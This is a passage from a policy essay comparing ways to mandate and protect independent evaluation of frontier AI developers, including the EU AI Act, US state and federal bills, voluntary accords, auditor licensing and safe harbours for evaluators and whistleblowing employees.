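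The European Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. Its AI Office can demand access to the model through an interface, or to source code, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't come with a schedule of inspections, so a model may never face such an evaluation.

The AI Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do their own "conformity assessment", so a completed assessment isn't evidence that an outsider checked the system. Fortune describes the Act's assessment for high-risk uses, such as loan decisions, as external.

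In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three state laws, calls the summer's incidents a "warning shot". Illinois has gone furthest on audits with SB 315, but a developer could go all of 2027 without having to get one under it. California has started with the supply of evaluators. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills.

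Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Under the bill, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026), experts outside the laboratories would judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Fathom, which invented independent verification organizations (IVOs), helped draft the bill.

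The White House accord is the least demanding. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. But the agreements don't cover hardware.

These measures cover different layers. The EU Code's external evaluations concern the model, the FRONTIER Act concerns the organisation's safety framework, and NPR describes the accord as covering safety practices, capabilities and whether systems follow human intentions. The measures include little inspection of hardware. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training computation but doesn't require routine outside checks of the figure, and the proposed Chip Security Act concerns only where exported chips end up. A developer could therefore comply with all these measures without anyone verifying its chips or its reported compute.

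### Licensed auditors, government inspectors or voluntary agreements

Supporters of private auditors under public oversight argue that specialist firms can hire and adapt faster than a ministry. The Fortune commentary compares these firms to the inspectors, auditors and insurers that emerged around earlier technologies, and predicts that the FRONTIER Act will create a market that draws engineers away from AI laboratories. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has told one of the bill's sponsors that the company supports its provision on independent verification organisations (IVOs).

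A licence doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the company can still choose the most lenient licensed auditor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that letting companies pick their auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. An oversight body could avoid this by assigning auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. Companies would probably object that an assigned auditor might also work for a rival, so the body would need strict confidentiality rules.

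Some critics who want AI treated more like medicine told CNBC that the present system is like letting drug companies sell products without regulatory clearance. At a 2024 workshop, the researcher Deb Raji pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration as a useful case to study. Government inspectors have an advantage, particularly in a full-stack evaluation, because a law can require cloud providers, chip designers and foundries to open their records, while a contract with a developer binds only the developer.

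Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments have enough technical expertise, capacity and agility to do all the work themselves. The EU partly addresses this by letting the AI Office appoint outside experts, but they come from the same pool that everyone else draws on. Inspectors also depend on political support. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a government with that view is unlikely to order many inspections.

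Supporters of voluntary arrangements say that evaluation methods are too new for fixed rules. The Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI believes that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access beforehand, and that assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest and control their findings. Voluntary arrangements have produced METR's assessment of four companies and the review of the Hugging Face incident.

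A company that expects an embarrassing result can decline the evaluation or narrow its scope. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approve the members of the assessor's team. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to accept that voluntary agreements aren't enough, since both supported the California bills and OpenAI says it would prefer a federal requirement. Freedman thinks companies should practise working with evaluators in the meantime. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the practice as a substitute for a legal requirement.

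For a full-stack evaluation, combining these arrangements looks more workable than relying on any one of them. An overseer could choose licensed private teams to do most of the testing, and a public authority could use its powers to get the records that suppliers won't hand over.

### Legal protection for evaluators and their sources

A researcher who attacks a model without permission may break the company's terms of service, lose their account or face a lawsuit, even if they aim to report the flaw. In 2024, researchers published an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbour", meaning a promise not to punish good-faith research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that they wanted both legal and technical protections. A promise not to sue is of limited use if the company closes the researcher's account.

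Existing protections come mostly from software security. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council wants the law to cover tests for other problems too, such as discrimination and harmful answers. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that a flaw in a model may affect every company that builds on it, and that there is no settled rule for whom the finder should tell.

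Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, so that careless auditors remain liable. The incidents in 2026 show why this limit matters. A company that was attacked because an evaluator left a test connected to the internet never agreed to take part in the test, and a developer's safe harbour can't waive that company's right to sue. If a law protected all well-meant testing, the company might have to pay for the damage itself.

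Safe harbours for outsiders also don't protect the employees who talk to them. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews, whatever the reason for the dismissals. A law could help by protecting employees who truthfully answer an accredited evaluator's questions, and by making the evaluator responsible for keeping trade secrets confidential.
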